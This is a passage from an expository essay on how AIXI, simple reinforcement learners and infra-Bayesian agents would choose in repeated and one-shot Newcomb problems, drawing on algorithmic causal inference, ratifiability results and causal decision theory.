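With a penalty of 100 bits and no reason to explore, AIXI two-boxes in the first game. Against a good predictor, it finds the opaque box empty and keeps two-boxing with the same result. After 1,000 games, the predictor has a perfect record. Programs with random lists of contents have almost no weight left, but a program in which the box is always empty fits the record as well as causal dependence does, so AIXI still has no reason to change its choice.

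The number of exceptions then determines how much AIXI can learn. If it one-boxes in a few of the 1,000 games and finds the million each time, a fixed-content program has to specify which games had a full box. The table gives the number of bits this takes when the exceptions follow no pattern, excluding the few bits needed to state how many there were.

| Games of one-boxing in 1,000 | Bits to list them |
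|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about 10 |
| 10 | about 78 |
| 12 | about 91 |
| 100 | about 464 |
| 500 | about 995 |

With a penalty of 100 bits, 12 irregular exceptions in 1,000 games are enough to pass the decision threshold. If AIXI instead one-boxes in every 80th game, it still makes 12 exceptions, but a fixed-content program can replace the list of exceptions with a short rule. An agent that always one-boxes has the same problem, because a program in which the box is always full also fits the agent's observations.

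### Shared information and the direction of causes

The limit on what matches can show has a counterpart in a general theory of causal inference. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, wanted to infer causes from similarities between single objects, without the repeated samples that statistical methods need. They describe each object as a string and measure how much information two strings share, using Kolmogorov complexity K:

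```
I(x : y)  =  K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)
```

The formula adds the lengths of the shortest programs for *x* and *y* separately, then subtracts the length of the shortest program for both, ignoring constants that do not depend on the strings. If the result, the shared information, is well above zero, the causal principle implies that one object influenced the other or that something else influenced both. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) illustrates the principle with two T-shirts from different companies. If both have the same sophisticated pattern, nobody would believe that the designers came up with it independently.

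In Newcomb's problem, *x* can be the list of the agent's choices and *y* the list of the box's contents. If the choices look like 1,000 coin tosses and the predictor is always right, each list has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, and so does the pair. The lists therefore share about 1,000 bits, which calls for a causal explanation. If the agent always two-boxes, each list takes only a few bits to describe, so they can share only a few. *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors* (2010) states that the shared information is large only if the strings are complex and a much shorter program can generate them together.

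A long sequence of matches between an agent's choices and the boxes' contents is strong evidence of causal dependence only if the sequence is also complex. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who each write down the same 1,000 binary digits. It seems obvious that they communicated, but the match loses its significance once someone notices that the digits are those of π, because both could have thought of π independently. Similarly, if an agent chose its boxes by the digits of π, a fixed-content program could easily reproduce the contents.

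How much information two objects share also depends on background knowledge. The genomes of two unrelated people share a great deal because both are human. Janzing and Schölkopf take that as given and consider only the similarity that remains. An agent that already knows how it makes its choices, and knows that the predictor knows too, may find no remaining similarity for a further causal link to explain. Janzing and Schölkopf leave open how much shared information counts as significant for real objects.

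The principle establishes a link between choices and contents but not its direction, because the measure of shared information is symmetric. Marx and Vreeken (2021) explain in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* that describing one variable and then a second given the first takes as many bits, up to a constant, as describing them in the opposite order. Inferring the direction therefore requires a further assumption.

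They assume that a cause and the mechanism by which it acts contain no information about each other. In their example of altitude and temperature, lifting a city into the air would make it colder, but turning on the heating in every house would not lower the city. If the assumption holds, describing the distribution of the cause and then the mechanism takes fewer bits than describing the distribution of the effect and then the distribution of the cause given the effect.

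This test is of little use in Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes each action half the time and both kinds of prediction are equally reliable, swapping choices and contents leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the two descriptions are equally long. Marx and Vreeken also assume that no unobserved third factor influences both variables, which excludes the common-cause hypothesis.

Janzing and Schölkopf allow for that hypothesis. They consider two machines that only ever emit one string, which is the same for both. Statistical methods find no dependence between the outputs, because neither varies. Under the algorithmic principle, the match still needs an explanation, such as one engineer having designed both machines. A predictor that runs the agent's own code would be a similar case. AIXI cannot use this explanation in full, because its programs receive the actions as input.

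### Watching 1,000 other players

The defender offered the example of the 1,000 players to give AIXI the evidence that any human player would have. A critic replied that if one-boxers and two-boxers are about equally common and appear in no order, the choices take 1,000 bits to write down. A program that lists choices and contents independently needs 2,000 bits, so its weight is lower than that of a program that writes the list once by a factor of up to 2^1000. The critic argued that AIXI would find a way to write the list once. The defender agreed, and thought that the shorter program would be a common-cause explanation, in which the same facts about each player determine both the prediction and the choice. AIXI had the same information about the players as the predictor did, so it should also be able to predict their choices.

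The 1,000-bit saving favours causal dependence in AIXI's own game only indirectly. AIXI observes the other players' choices, so every program has to produce them as well as the contents of the boxes. Any program that connects the two saves the same 1,000 bits, whether the contents of AIXI's own box are already fixed or depend on AIXI's action, so the saving cancels when these programs are compared directly.

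Watching 1,000 games played by others can still change AIXI's choice by eliminating programs that contain no predictor. Suppose that before the games these programs have a weight of 1. Among programs with a predictor, those that fix the content of AIXI's box have a weight of 2^(−40), and those that make the content depend on AIXI's action have 2^(−45). AIXI would two-box. The games then reduce the weight of the programs without a predictor to almost nothing. Fixed content leads dependence by only 5 bits, so dependence now has a share of about 3 percent, and AIXI one-boxes. If fixed content had led by 12 bits, AIXI would still two-box, and watching another million players would not change its choice, because the games do not affect that lead.

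The critic also doubted that the predictor's record is much evidence about how well it can predict AIXI. Someone who watched a program predict the output of simple programs, whose code they could read and run themselves, would not conclude that it could predict a human decision. AIXI differs from any agent whose behaviour it can compute even more than a human differs from those simple programs. If AIXI learns only that the predictor is good with agents unlike itself, it has little evidence either way about its own game.

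One version of this worry was that AIXI was in a special position because it alone had watched the others play. The defender replied that the predictor could draw a number from 1 to 2,000 for each player and let the player watch 1,000 games only if it drew a 1. In the defender's example, the predictor draws a 1 for both AIXI and the 965th player AIXI sees. AIXI watches the extra games along with that player, so it sees 2,000 correct predictions in total. This shows that watching other games does not always make the prediction fail, but it is only one case, and it involves a player other than AIXI.

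### Repeated games in a house

In the critic's counterexample, AIXI plays for itself. It lives in a house with $100 and receives a reward in every cycle in which the house contains at least $1. It plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, and the money is delivered to the house. At first it knows nothing about the predictor, so it takes both boxes and spends the $1,000 on a better door, because burglars might otherwise leave it with nothing. Until the door arrives, more money would only attract thieves, so AIXI takes only the opaque box, which it expects to be empty, and receives a million dollars.

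AIXI then arranges bank collections and offshore accounts. It wants a large sum at some times and not at others, so it switches between one-boxing and two-boxing, and the predictor is right every time. The critic concluded that programs which use AIXI's action to set the box's content would eventually dominate, and that AIXI would then one-box only when it wanted a million.

The house gives AIXI a reason to one-box that doesn't depend on its beliefs about the predictor, so it is no longer limited to observing empty boxes. Reward here is not the same as money, so the threshold of 0.001 does not apply directly, but the evidence still accumulates in the same way.

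The defender replied that simpler hypotheses would explain the record better, because a capable predictor could foresee what AIXI would do. This reply is stronger in the house example than it would be if AIXI's choices were random, because any program that fits AIXI's observations must already simulate the door, the burglars and the bank. Adding a rule such as "AIXI takes one box while the door is on order" might take only 30 more bits. If the rule predicts every choice correctly, the matches can favor causal dependence over it by at most 30 bits. With a penalty of 100 bits, causal dependence would still be 70 bits behind.

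If the rule correctly predicts only 90 percent of AIXI's choices, the rival must also specify where it fails, which adds about 0.47 bits per game on average. Including the 30 bits for the rule, the rival's extra length passes 90 bits after about 130 games, when AIXI would cross the threshold in a game with the standard payoffs, and reaches 100 bits after about 150. The critic's conclusion therefore requires AIXI's choices to be irregular even to someone who knows the state of the house. Neither side in the debate examined whether they would be.

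### Whether repeated play is still Newcomb's problem

The defender's second objection was that a repeated Newcomb's problem is a different problem. An agent that plays many times can one-box today to influence tomorrow's prediction, which is an ordinary causal reason that counts in every decision theory. It can also commit itself in advance. The defender added that the household game fails for another reason, since Newcomb's problem assumes that the agent always wants the million.

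Someone else suggested practice rounds with play money for agents that can't learn any other way. The defender replied that nobody has to prefer a million in play money to a thousand. The answer to this was that people compete hard over worthless prizes, and that play money now can represent real money later.

Some published versions of the problem include earlier games. In *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, the predictor has already played hundreds of times "with you and other people" and has never been wrong. AIXI's evidence can therefore legitimately include a record of its own games. Future games, however, change the problem, because AIXI's current choice could influence later predictions. If AIXI knows that the current game is its last, its earlier games are only evidence about the box in front of it.

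Repetition introduces one more fixed-content hypothesis, in which the predictor expects AIXI to repeat its last choice. The box's content then depends on AIXI's previous action, as the chronological condition allows, but not on its current one. A program for this hypothesis fits long runs of the same choice with almost no extra program length, but fails each time AIXI switches. It can be distinguished from causal dependence only by those switches.

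### Choosing by coin toss

A random choice should defeat any rival that forecasts AIXI's reasoning. Whether it does so depends on where the randomness comes from.

Suppose AIXI watches a coin land, then one-boxes on heads and two-boxes on tails. The tosses are percepts, so every program that fits the history already contains them. A rival program can use a stored toss to fill the box before the coin lands. It predicts every match between the box's content and AIXI's action without a separate list of contents, and it keeps the content fixed whatever action AIXI gives it as input. The tosses count against a predictor who foresees only AIXI's habits, but not against one who foresees the coin.

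AIXI can tell whether the opaque box's contents depend on the coin or on its action only if it sometimes acts against the coin. If heads calls for taking one box and AIXI takes both, the rival program predicts a payoff of $1,001,000, while causal dependence predicts $1,000. These departures must be irregular, or a short extra rule would let the rival program account for them.

A designer could instead let a random source choose AIXI's actions, with no percept revealing them beforehand. Programs then get the actions only as input. Any fixed-content program has to list the contents, and each match between action and contents adds one bit of evidence for dependence. The designer would have to change AIXI to do this, because AIXI as defined always takes the action with the highest score.

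An ordinary predictor without access to the random source would be right only half the time. Any mistake would eliminate the programs in which the content always follows the action, so the test can count heavily against dependence as well as for it. The defender had excluded random players from the 1,000 because the predictor could not predict them.

Nozick's rules, under which the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to decide by coin toss, produce a different result. An agent that tosses a coin, gets heads and takes only the opaque box then finds it empty, which rules out every program that fills the box whenever the agent one-boxes. A program that makes the content depend on both the action and the method of choosing would still fit the evidence, but it would need extra bits.

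### A sealed box and a stated rule

In the defender's story, the boxes for AIXI's game stand in view during all the earlier games, and nobody touches them. Human players find this kind of evidence persuasive, but for AIXI it counts only against mechanisms that would have left a visible trace. If AIXI watches other players' boxes between the choice and the opening and sees no trapdoor move, it has some reason to doubt that its own box has one. But a program that computes the content only when the box opens, or one with backward causation, produces the same view of an untouched box.

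The effect of the observation depends on how much of the weight of causal dependence belonged to programs with visible tampering. If half did, the penalty rises by one bit. If 99 percent did, it rises by 6.6 bits, which would turn a penalty of 5 bits into 11.6 and change AIXI's choice to two-boxing. A video of the money going into AIXI's own box would be more decisive, because AIXI would then know the content before acting, as if the box were transparent.

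The predictor can also tell AIXI the rules. AIXI receives a spoken sentence as another percept, and a program only has to reproduce the words to fit that percept, whether or not they are true in the world it simulates. The words become evidence if AIXI has found that such statements are usually followed by what they describe. One participant said AIXI would first have to learn English and practise on problems stated in words. What it then did would depend on its history and its universal machine. The defender thought this was irrelevant, because AIXI is supposed to have whatever background knowledge the problem's human audience has.

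Both sides assumed that AIXI believes the rules but drew opposite conclusions. One participant argued that an AIXI convinced of the predictor's accuracy must give most of its weight to programs in which the box's content varies with the choice, and that an AIXI that didn't do so had, by definition, not received enough evidence. The defender argued that an AIXI convinced that the content was settled in advance must give most of its weight to programs in which the content is fixed.

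One side relied on the rule that the content does not change after the predictor has filled the box, and the other on the rule that the content matches the choice. When AIXI feeds both actions into a program with fixed content, the predictor is wrong about one of them. In a causal-dependence program, the predictor is right about both, but the content varies with the action. No program can satisfy both rules for both actions, because the content would have to stay the same and also change, so no amount of testimony can shift AIXI's weight to such a program.

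## What learning agents do in repeated Newcomb problems

With a penalty of 100 bits, AIXI needs dozens of informative games before it one-boxes. Some participants in online discussions thought a much cruder learner would learn to one-box more easily, claiming that any toy reinforcement learner would do so in repeated games because one-boxing earns more money. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and increasingly favours the actions that have earned the highest rewards. A simple reinforcement learner has no hypotheses about predictors, so it has no complexity penalty to overcome. Whether it learns to one-box depends mainly on what the predictor responds to.

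### A predictor that foresees each action

The simplest learner keeps a table of the average reward each action has brought so far. In most games it takes the action with the higher average, but in a few, say one in 100, it explores by taking the other.

Suppose the predictor is right about 90 percent of the learner's choices, including the exploratory ones. The average payoff settles near $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so the learner one-boxes, which matches the forum claim. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that this version of the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action.

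Even in repeated Newcomb problems, the learner has to explore. If it never tries one-boxing, it won't learn how much one-boxing pays, and the same is true of an AIXI that always two-boxes.

A predictor who expects the learner to repeat its last choice also fits the standard model if the table has separate entries for "one-boxed last time" and "two-boxed last time". Two-boxing gains the learner $1,000 now but loses it $1,000,000 in the next game. A learner that counts future rewards therefore one-boxes, unless it values a dollar in the next game at less than a thousandth of a dollar now.

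### Rewards that depend on the policy

Bell and colleagues studied environments that respond to the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each action in each state. In their example, a self-driving car chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, and careful driving looks good in the data. But if the whole fleet always drives carefully, people learn this and cut in front of the cars, so careful driving works less well than the data suggested.

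A Newcomblike decision process is an environment with a set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor for future rewards, and two functions that determine the next state and the reward. These functions take the state and the action as inputs, as in a Markov decision process, but they also take the policy.

Newcomb's problem needs only one state. Bell and colleagues use a large prize of 10 and a small prize of 5. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*, whichever action the agent then draws. The expected rewards are:

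```
one-boxing        =  10p
two-boxing        =  10p + 5
policy as a whole =  p·10p + (1 − p)·(10p + 5)  =  5 + 5p
```

Under any fixed policy, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing. But the agent's expected payoff rises with *p*, its probability of one-boxing, from 5 if it always two-boxes to 10 if it always one-boxes.

A coin toss can distinguish a predictor of policies from one that foresees each action. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin before every game and one-boxes only on heads. A perfect predictor of actions foresees the result of each toss, but a predictor of policies knows only that the probability of one-boxing, *p*, is one half.

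| What the predictor responds to | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The action drawn | 10 | 5 |
| The policy | 5 | 10 |

A learner that fills in its table during these games will prefer one-boxing against the first predictor and two-boxing against the second.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of actions. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable policy, which means that every action the policy ever takes has the highest expected reward *given that policy*. They assume that the learner takes its best-rated action with a probability that approaches 1, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Common methods meet the second condition when the learner tries every action infinitely often and adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate, and when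 small changes in the policy change the environment only slightly.

The name comes from a doctrine in philosophical decision theory. Roughly, the doctrine is that a decision is rational only if, once the agent has made it, no other act has a higher expected utility than the chosen one. In the theorem, the policy corresponds to the decision, and the action drawn from it corresponds to the act.

Always two-boxing is the only policy that passes this test, because two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing at every *p*. If the agent always one-boxes, the box is full, and it gets 10 when two-boxing would pay 15. If it always two-boxes, the box is empty, and it gets 5 when one-boxing would pay nothing. A learner that meets the theorem's conditions therefore cannot converge to one-boxing, even though always one-boxing would earn twice as much as always two-boxing. This means the forum claim is not true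 of all predictors.

A ratifiable policy can also be the best one, as in Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether the agent will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits in the predicted city. Suppose survival is worth 10 and Death's prediction depends on the agent's policy. An agent that always chooses one city would do better in the other. Only an even mixture of the two is strongly ratifiable, and it is also the best policy, with an expected reward of 5.

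Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the policy, but a learner may still fail to reach it. In a problem where the policy can converge only to an even mix of actions, a learner that always gives its favourite action a probability close to 1 cannot converge. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which even learners that change their probabilities gradually almost surely never settle on the only strongly ratifiable policy.

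### Ways to one-box all the same

The theorem assumes that the learner never stops exploring. A learner that eventually stops trying two-boxing never collects the evidence that would move it away from one-boxing. Bell and colleagues show that its final policy need only be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always one-boxing.

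A learner that keeps exploring can also one-box in nearly every game without its policy ever converging. With the payoffs above, suppose that it explores in one game out of 100 and has so far found one-boxing better. Then *p* is 0.99, so one-boxing pays 9.9 on average and taking both boxes, which it rarely does, pays 14.9.

These games gradually raise the recorded average for two-boxing above 9.9, and the learner switches to two-boxing. *p* is then 0.01, so two-boxing pays only 5.1. The recorded average soon drops below 9.9, and the learner returns to one-boxing. For the average to stay near 9.9, roughly half of the two-boxing games must come from each phase. The learner therefore takes both boxes in only about 2 percent of its games and earns about 9.9 per game.

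A learner that starts out two-boxing does worse. It records 5.1 for two-boxing and 0.1 for exploratory one-boxing, so it never switches and earns about 5.05 per game. The first few games can determine which of the two outcomes a learner reaches.

Bell and colleagues also prove that when exploration fades to zero, two actions can both keep a positive share of the games in the long run only if always taking one earns as much as always taking the other. Always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so the shares can't settle at a split such as 70 to 30. If they settle at all, one action takes up practically every game, and the theorems allow that action to be one-boxing. The forum claim is false as a rule about where policies converge, but it may describe what some learners do most of the time.

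The result is more dependable when the table lists values for whole policies. Earlier work that Bell and colleagues discuss used this approach, and such learners usually end up with the best policy among those they consider. Suppose a learner commits to one policy for 100 games at a time and records the average payoff for each block. Always one-boxing gets an entry of 10 and always two-boxing an entry of 5.

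### The simulations of 2021

Bell and colleagues simulated related games in which a learner may have to randomize its actions, so the results bear more on convergence than on the choice between one box and two. One game was an asymmetric Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability *x*, the expected reward is 10*x* in Damascus and 10 − 5*x* in Aleppo. These rewards are equal when *x* is 2/3, which is both the only strongly ratifiable policy and the best one.

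The learners used a softmax rule, which gives better-rated actions higher probabilities. At high temperatures the probabilities are nearly equal, and as the temperature falls the learner shifts towards almost always choosing the best-rated action. In game *n* the temperature was *n*^(−α), so a larger α meant faster cooling. Each value of α was tested in 20,000 runs of 5,000 games, with 510,000 runs for values between 0.5 and 0.55. A run counted as a success if the final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5, since the estimate should be about 6.7 under the ratifiable mixture and 5 for a learner that always goes there. Learners succeeded reliably when cooling was slow enough, and the success curve had an unexplained kink at α = 0.5.

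The other game was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. None of the five softmax runs showed signs of settling. In five other runs, a learner that explored 1 percent of the time kept switching its preferred action, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjectured that these learners never converge in this game but could not prove it.

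### Planning for the worst case

All the agents so far estimate averages. An infra-Bayesian agent works with a set of probability distributions and assigns no probabilities to its members. Uncertainty without probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty. The agent values each policy by the lowest expected reward it gets under any distribution in the set, then picks the policy with the highest such value. If the set has only one member, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian.

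Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent of this kind and tried it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The predictor read the agent's policy and predicted one-boxing with a probability that depended on *p* and on the predictor's accuracy, written here as *A*:

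```
P(predicts one-boxing)   =  p·(2A − 1) + (1 − A)
expected reward          =  10·P(predicts one-boxing) + (1 − p)
```

Raising *p* increases the expected reward when 10 × (2*A* − 1) exceeds 1, which requires an accuracy above 0.55. The formula gives these rewards for the two pure policies:

| Predictor's accuracy | Always one-boxing | Always two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 | $1 |
| 90% | $9 | $2 |
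| 55% | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 50% | $5 | $6 |

Aryal and colleagues found that, averaged over 1,000 episodes, their agent chose the better policy and earned the corresponding reward at every predictor accuracy they tried. They describe this as outperforming classical decision theories, but they did not include a causal or evidential agent in the Newcomb simulation. Instead, they argue that a causal agent would two-box and that an evidential agent would one-box for the wrong reason.

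The agent also had nothing to learn. It already knew the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and that the predictor reads its policy, so repeating the game 1,000 times only averaged out chance. Worst-case planning seems to have made little difference either, because the rules were fully known and there were hardly any possibilities to take the worst case over. The agent one-boxes because it compares whole policies, and an ordinary expected-value calculation over the same policies gives the same answer.

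In a separate experiment, Aryal and colleagues compared infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents. The agents chose between two slot-machine arms that paid 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also carried a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability for it. Regret in the table is how much less an agent is expected to earn than someone who knew the true world. The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action they rated best.

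| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Without a probability, the agent could not be misled by a badly wrong one, but when most worlds were safe, its regret was nearly 100 times as high as with a correct probability.

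An agent without weights can still two-box, even if the causal-dependence hypothesis carries no complexity penalty. Suppose its set contains AIXI's three hypotheses about the standard problem: the box is full, the box is empty, or the content depends on the action. The worst case for one-boxing is an empty box and $0, while the worst case for two-boxing is $1,000. An agent that compares worst cases therefore two-boxes, however short the causal-dependence program is. Its choice depends on whether the set includes a hypothesis in which the box stays empty when the agent one-boxes.

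### Contradictions in the repeated game

The forum post *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* rules out that possibility in how it models a perfect predictor. Each state of the model includes a predicted policy. If the agent acts against the prediction, the model treats this as a logical contradiction and the simulated world stops.

The post assigns a loss of 0 to finding the million and 1 to finding $1,000. If the prediction is wrong, the world stops, which counts as a loss of 0. One-boxing therefore has a loss of 0 whatever the predictor expected, while two-boxing has a loss of 1 if the predictor expected it. The agent minimizes its worst-case loss, so it one-boxes, and the same holds for any number of games. A learner with this model among its hypotheses must learn to one-box to achieve low regret in the repeated game.

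The programs that stop producing output when AIXI contradicts a prediction work similarly to the infra-Bayesian model, but AIXI counts the missing output as zero reward. The infra-Bayesian model counts a contradiction as the best possible outcome, so a pessimistic agent never bases its plans on one happening.

The method can fail when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. In the model's worst case, the predictor expects the agent to two-box, so the box is always empty. Even if the agent would one-box on seeing a full box, it never sees one and so never contradicts the prediction. It learns to expect an empty box and takes the $1,000.

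If the predictor is noisy and sometimes fills the box by mistake, the agent gets occasional chances to one-box against the prediction. With a 1 percent probability of such a chance per game, the probability that a wrong prediction goes 500 games without being contradicted is about 0.7 percent. Over enough games, the agent's best policy in the model is then to one-box when it sees a full box.

### What a table of averages contains

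One forum participant wrote that a reinforcement learner in the repeated game comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to appear. That description attributes too much to a learner that keeps only average payoffs. After many games against a predictor that forecasts its actions with 90 percent accuracy, its table contains $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The table doesn't record the predictor or when the box was filled. A hidden trapdoor, backward causation and a common cause could all produce the same two averages.

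A learner with a detailed model may represent more than this, but we may not be able to tell from its choices. In the infra-Bayesian post, the model with predictions and contradictions is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing leads to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one, so an agent sees the same things and acts the same way with either model.

Forum participants also disagreed about whether reinforcement learners follow causal or evidential decision theory. The coin example suggests that the answer depends on whether the predictor predicts actions or policies. The averages in the table are the evidential expected values when it predicts actions. When it predicts policies, the averages differ by exactly the small prize, as in the causal calculation. Conditioning on the action gives the same result in this second case, because the action gives no further information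 about the box once the policy is known.

A learner's behaviour also depends on where its reward comes from. *Approval-directed Agency and the Decision Theory of Newcomb-like Problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer. If the overseer scores an action by its expected utility, it uses a decision theory to calculate the score, and the agent has a decision theory of its own. Suppose the overseer never looks in the box, assigns a fixed probability to its being full, and scores actions by the causal formula. Two-boxing then scores $1,000 more in every game. A learner that keeps averages of these scores will take both boxes even if the predictor foresees every action it takes.

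## How causal decision theorists treat a credence that the action matters

Under causal decision theory, an agent acts on its beliefs about what its action would bring about, and those beliefs can include some credence (degree of belief) that the content of the opaque box depends on its choice. An overseer who assigns one fixed probability to a full box has already assumed that the learner's action makes no difference to the content, an assumption that causal decision theory doesn't require.

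David Lewis's 1981 version of the theory has an explicit place for this credence. His dependency hypotheses, written *K*, are complete accounts of what does and does not depend causally on the agent's acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula:

```
value of a  =  Σ over K of   P(K) · U(K and a)
```

Here P(K) is the agent's credence in *K* before it acts, which is the same for every act, and U(K and a) is the value of doing *a* if *K* is true. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses *K* fall into the same three groups as AIXI's programs. If *w* is the credence that the content depends on the choice, one-boxing is again worth 1,000,000 × *w* − 1,000 dollars more than two-boxing. A causal decision theorist whose credence in dependence exceeds 0.001 should therefore take one box. Her reason is causal, because she gives up $1,000 for a chance that her choice will cause her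 to get $1,000,000.

Textbook calculations often leave out the hypothesis that what is in the box causally depends on the action. *Egan and Agents*, for example, lists only two hypotheses, one with the million in the box and one without, and correctly concludes that two-boxing is better whatever credence each gets. Adding dependence as a third hypothesis, with a credence of only 0.002, makes the expected payoff of one-boxing $1,000 higher than that of two-boxing.

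### What counts toward the credence

Credence that the predictor is accurate differs from credence that the opaque box's content depends on the choice. Some philosophers think one-boxing is clearly rational if the predictor cannot be wrong, since the choice is then between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Howard Sobel's answer that an agent who one-boxes and finds the million would still have done better by taking both boxes. On this view, an agent can be certain that the content will match her choice, give no credence to dependence, and two-box.

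Dependence can also be partial. According to *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory*, Lewis denied that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would have produced, but he accepted such facts about the chances of outcomes. On one dependency hypothesis, therefore, the box might have a 70 percent chance of being full if the agent one-boxes and a 20 percent chance if the agent two-boxes. This difference is half what it would be under complete dependence, so one-boxing is better only if the agent's credence in the hypothesis exceeds 0.002.

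AIXI counts programs towards *w* by their rewards alone, so it includes both the trapdoor and the program that computes yesterday's test result from today's action. A causal decision theorist counts the trapdoor but not the second program, because she treats the test as a common cause that leaves the content fixed. Suppose programs with matching rewards have 2 percent of the total weight, and she interprets 4 percent of that share as real causal influence. Her *w* is then 0.0008, and two-boxing is better by $200. AIXI's *w* is 0.02, and one-boxing is better by $19,000. A causal decision theorist who takes her credences from the universal prior has to decide which programs describe causal influence, because code length doesn't determine this.

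### The reply that this is a different problem

Many causal decision theorists would say that an agent with any credence that her choice affects the prediction is not facing Newcomb's problem. James Joyce defines the problem so that the agent believes her choice will not affect the prediction, as Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) report in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*. Huw Price, who defends one-boxing, regards this as a point about terminology.

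The dominance argument for two-boxing requires the agent to be certain that its action doesn't affect what is in the opaque box. An agent with the universal prior can't be certain of this, because some causal-dependence programs always fit its history. If the definition of Newcomb's problem requires this certainty, such an agent never faces the problem, and the causal theorist's recommendation to two-box never applies to it.

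Near-certainty that the opaque box's content is fixed can be enough to support two-boxing with the standard prizes, but for any credence short of certainty, one-boxing is better for some prizes. An agent who applies a 20-bit complexity penalty to the causal-dependence hypothesis two-boxes in the standard problem. If the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box may hold $10,000,000, the same agent values one-boxing at about $8.50 more than two-boxing.

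The reply is still a fair defence of the thought experiment. Philosophers who stipulate that there is no influence want to know what an agent should do *given* that there is none, and an agent's doubts about the stipulation do not answer their question. But telling an agent that has those doubts that its problem is not Newcomb's problem does not help it choose.

### The reply that the result is harmless

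A causal decision theorist can also accept the arithmetic and deny that it is an objection, because she already holds that agents should act on their beliefs about the effects of their acts. Price and Liu note that if declining the $1,000 causes the predictor to have put the million in the box, causal and evidential decision theory agree on one-boxing. Bourne and Caddick Bourne add that the two theorists would still have different reasons, since the evidential theorist doesn't need to know whether the choice has any influence on the prediction.

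The difference in reasons shows up when the amount in the transparent box changes. Suppose a predictor is right 99 percent of the time about either choice, and an agent has a credence of 0.002 in dependence. She should one-box if the transparent box holds less than $2,000 by the causal calculation, or less than $980,000 by the evidential one. The two theories disagree for every amount in between, so a small credence in dependence doesn't make causal decision theory equivalent to evidential decision theory.

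I find no flaw in this reply as a defence of Lewis's formula, but two-boxers who accept it can no longer say that two-boxing is better whatever the agent believes. Their advice depends on the agent's credence that the action matters, and for an agent with the universal prior, that credence depends on the choice of programming language.

### Supposing a different act in a deterministic world

Even without a predictor, causal decision theorists face the question of whether an agent can influence the past. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature together settle what the agent does. If she keeps her hand down and asks what would have happened had she raised it, she has to suppose that either the past or the laws would have been different.

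Lewis's account of such suppositions holds the past fixed until just before the act, then allows a small violation of the laws. AIXI's short physics programs do something similar when they override the voltages on the robot's wires. The philosopher Cian Dorr and others hold the laws fixed and let the whole past differ, perhaps only slightly, which resembles the program that searches for another initial state. In Newcomb's problem, the content of the box stays the same on Lewis's account when the agent supposes a different act, but on Dorr's account a predictor who read the earlier state of the world might have predicted differently.

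The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets that make trouble for the first account. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes an agent who is certain of determinism and must either raise her arm or keep it down. The payoffs depend on whether yesterday's state of the universe, combined with the actual laws, guarantees that the arm stays down:

| | Arm guaranteed to stay down | Not guaranteed |
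|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

If she raises her arm, nothing guaranteed that it would stay down, so she loses $1. If she keeps it down, determinism implies that this was guaranteed, so she wins $1. But she cannot influence what happened yesterday or the actual laws, so on Lewis's account the left-hand column, where her arm was guaranteed to stay down, has the same probability *c* for both acts. Raising the arm is then worth 11*c* − 1 dollars and keeping it down 11*c* − 10. The causal calculation therefore favours raising the arm by $9, although she is certain to lose $1 if she does. *Causal Decision Theory is false* uses the same payoffs and concludes that the theory is refuted.

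Ahmed's other bet is about the laws. The agent is confident that a deterministic theory is true. She can assert or deny it, and she cares only about saying something true. Suppose the theory would be true if she asserted it. Then the past and the theory's laws lead to her assertion. If she had denied the theory given the same past, those laws could not have held, so her denial would also have been true. Denying the theory is therefore at least as good as asserting it, however confident she is that it is true.

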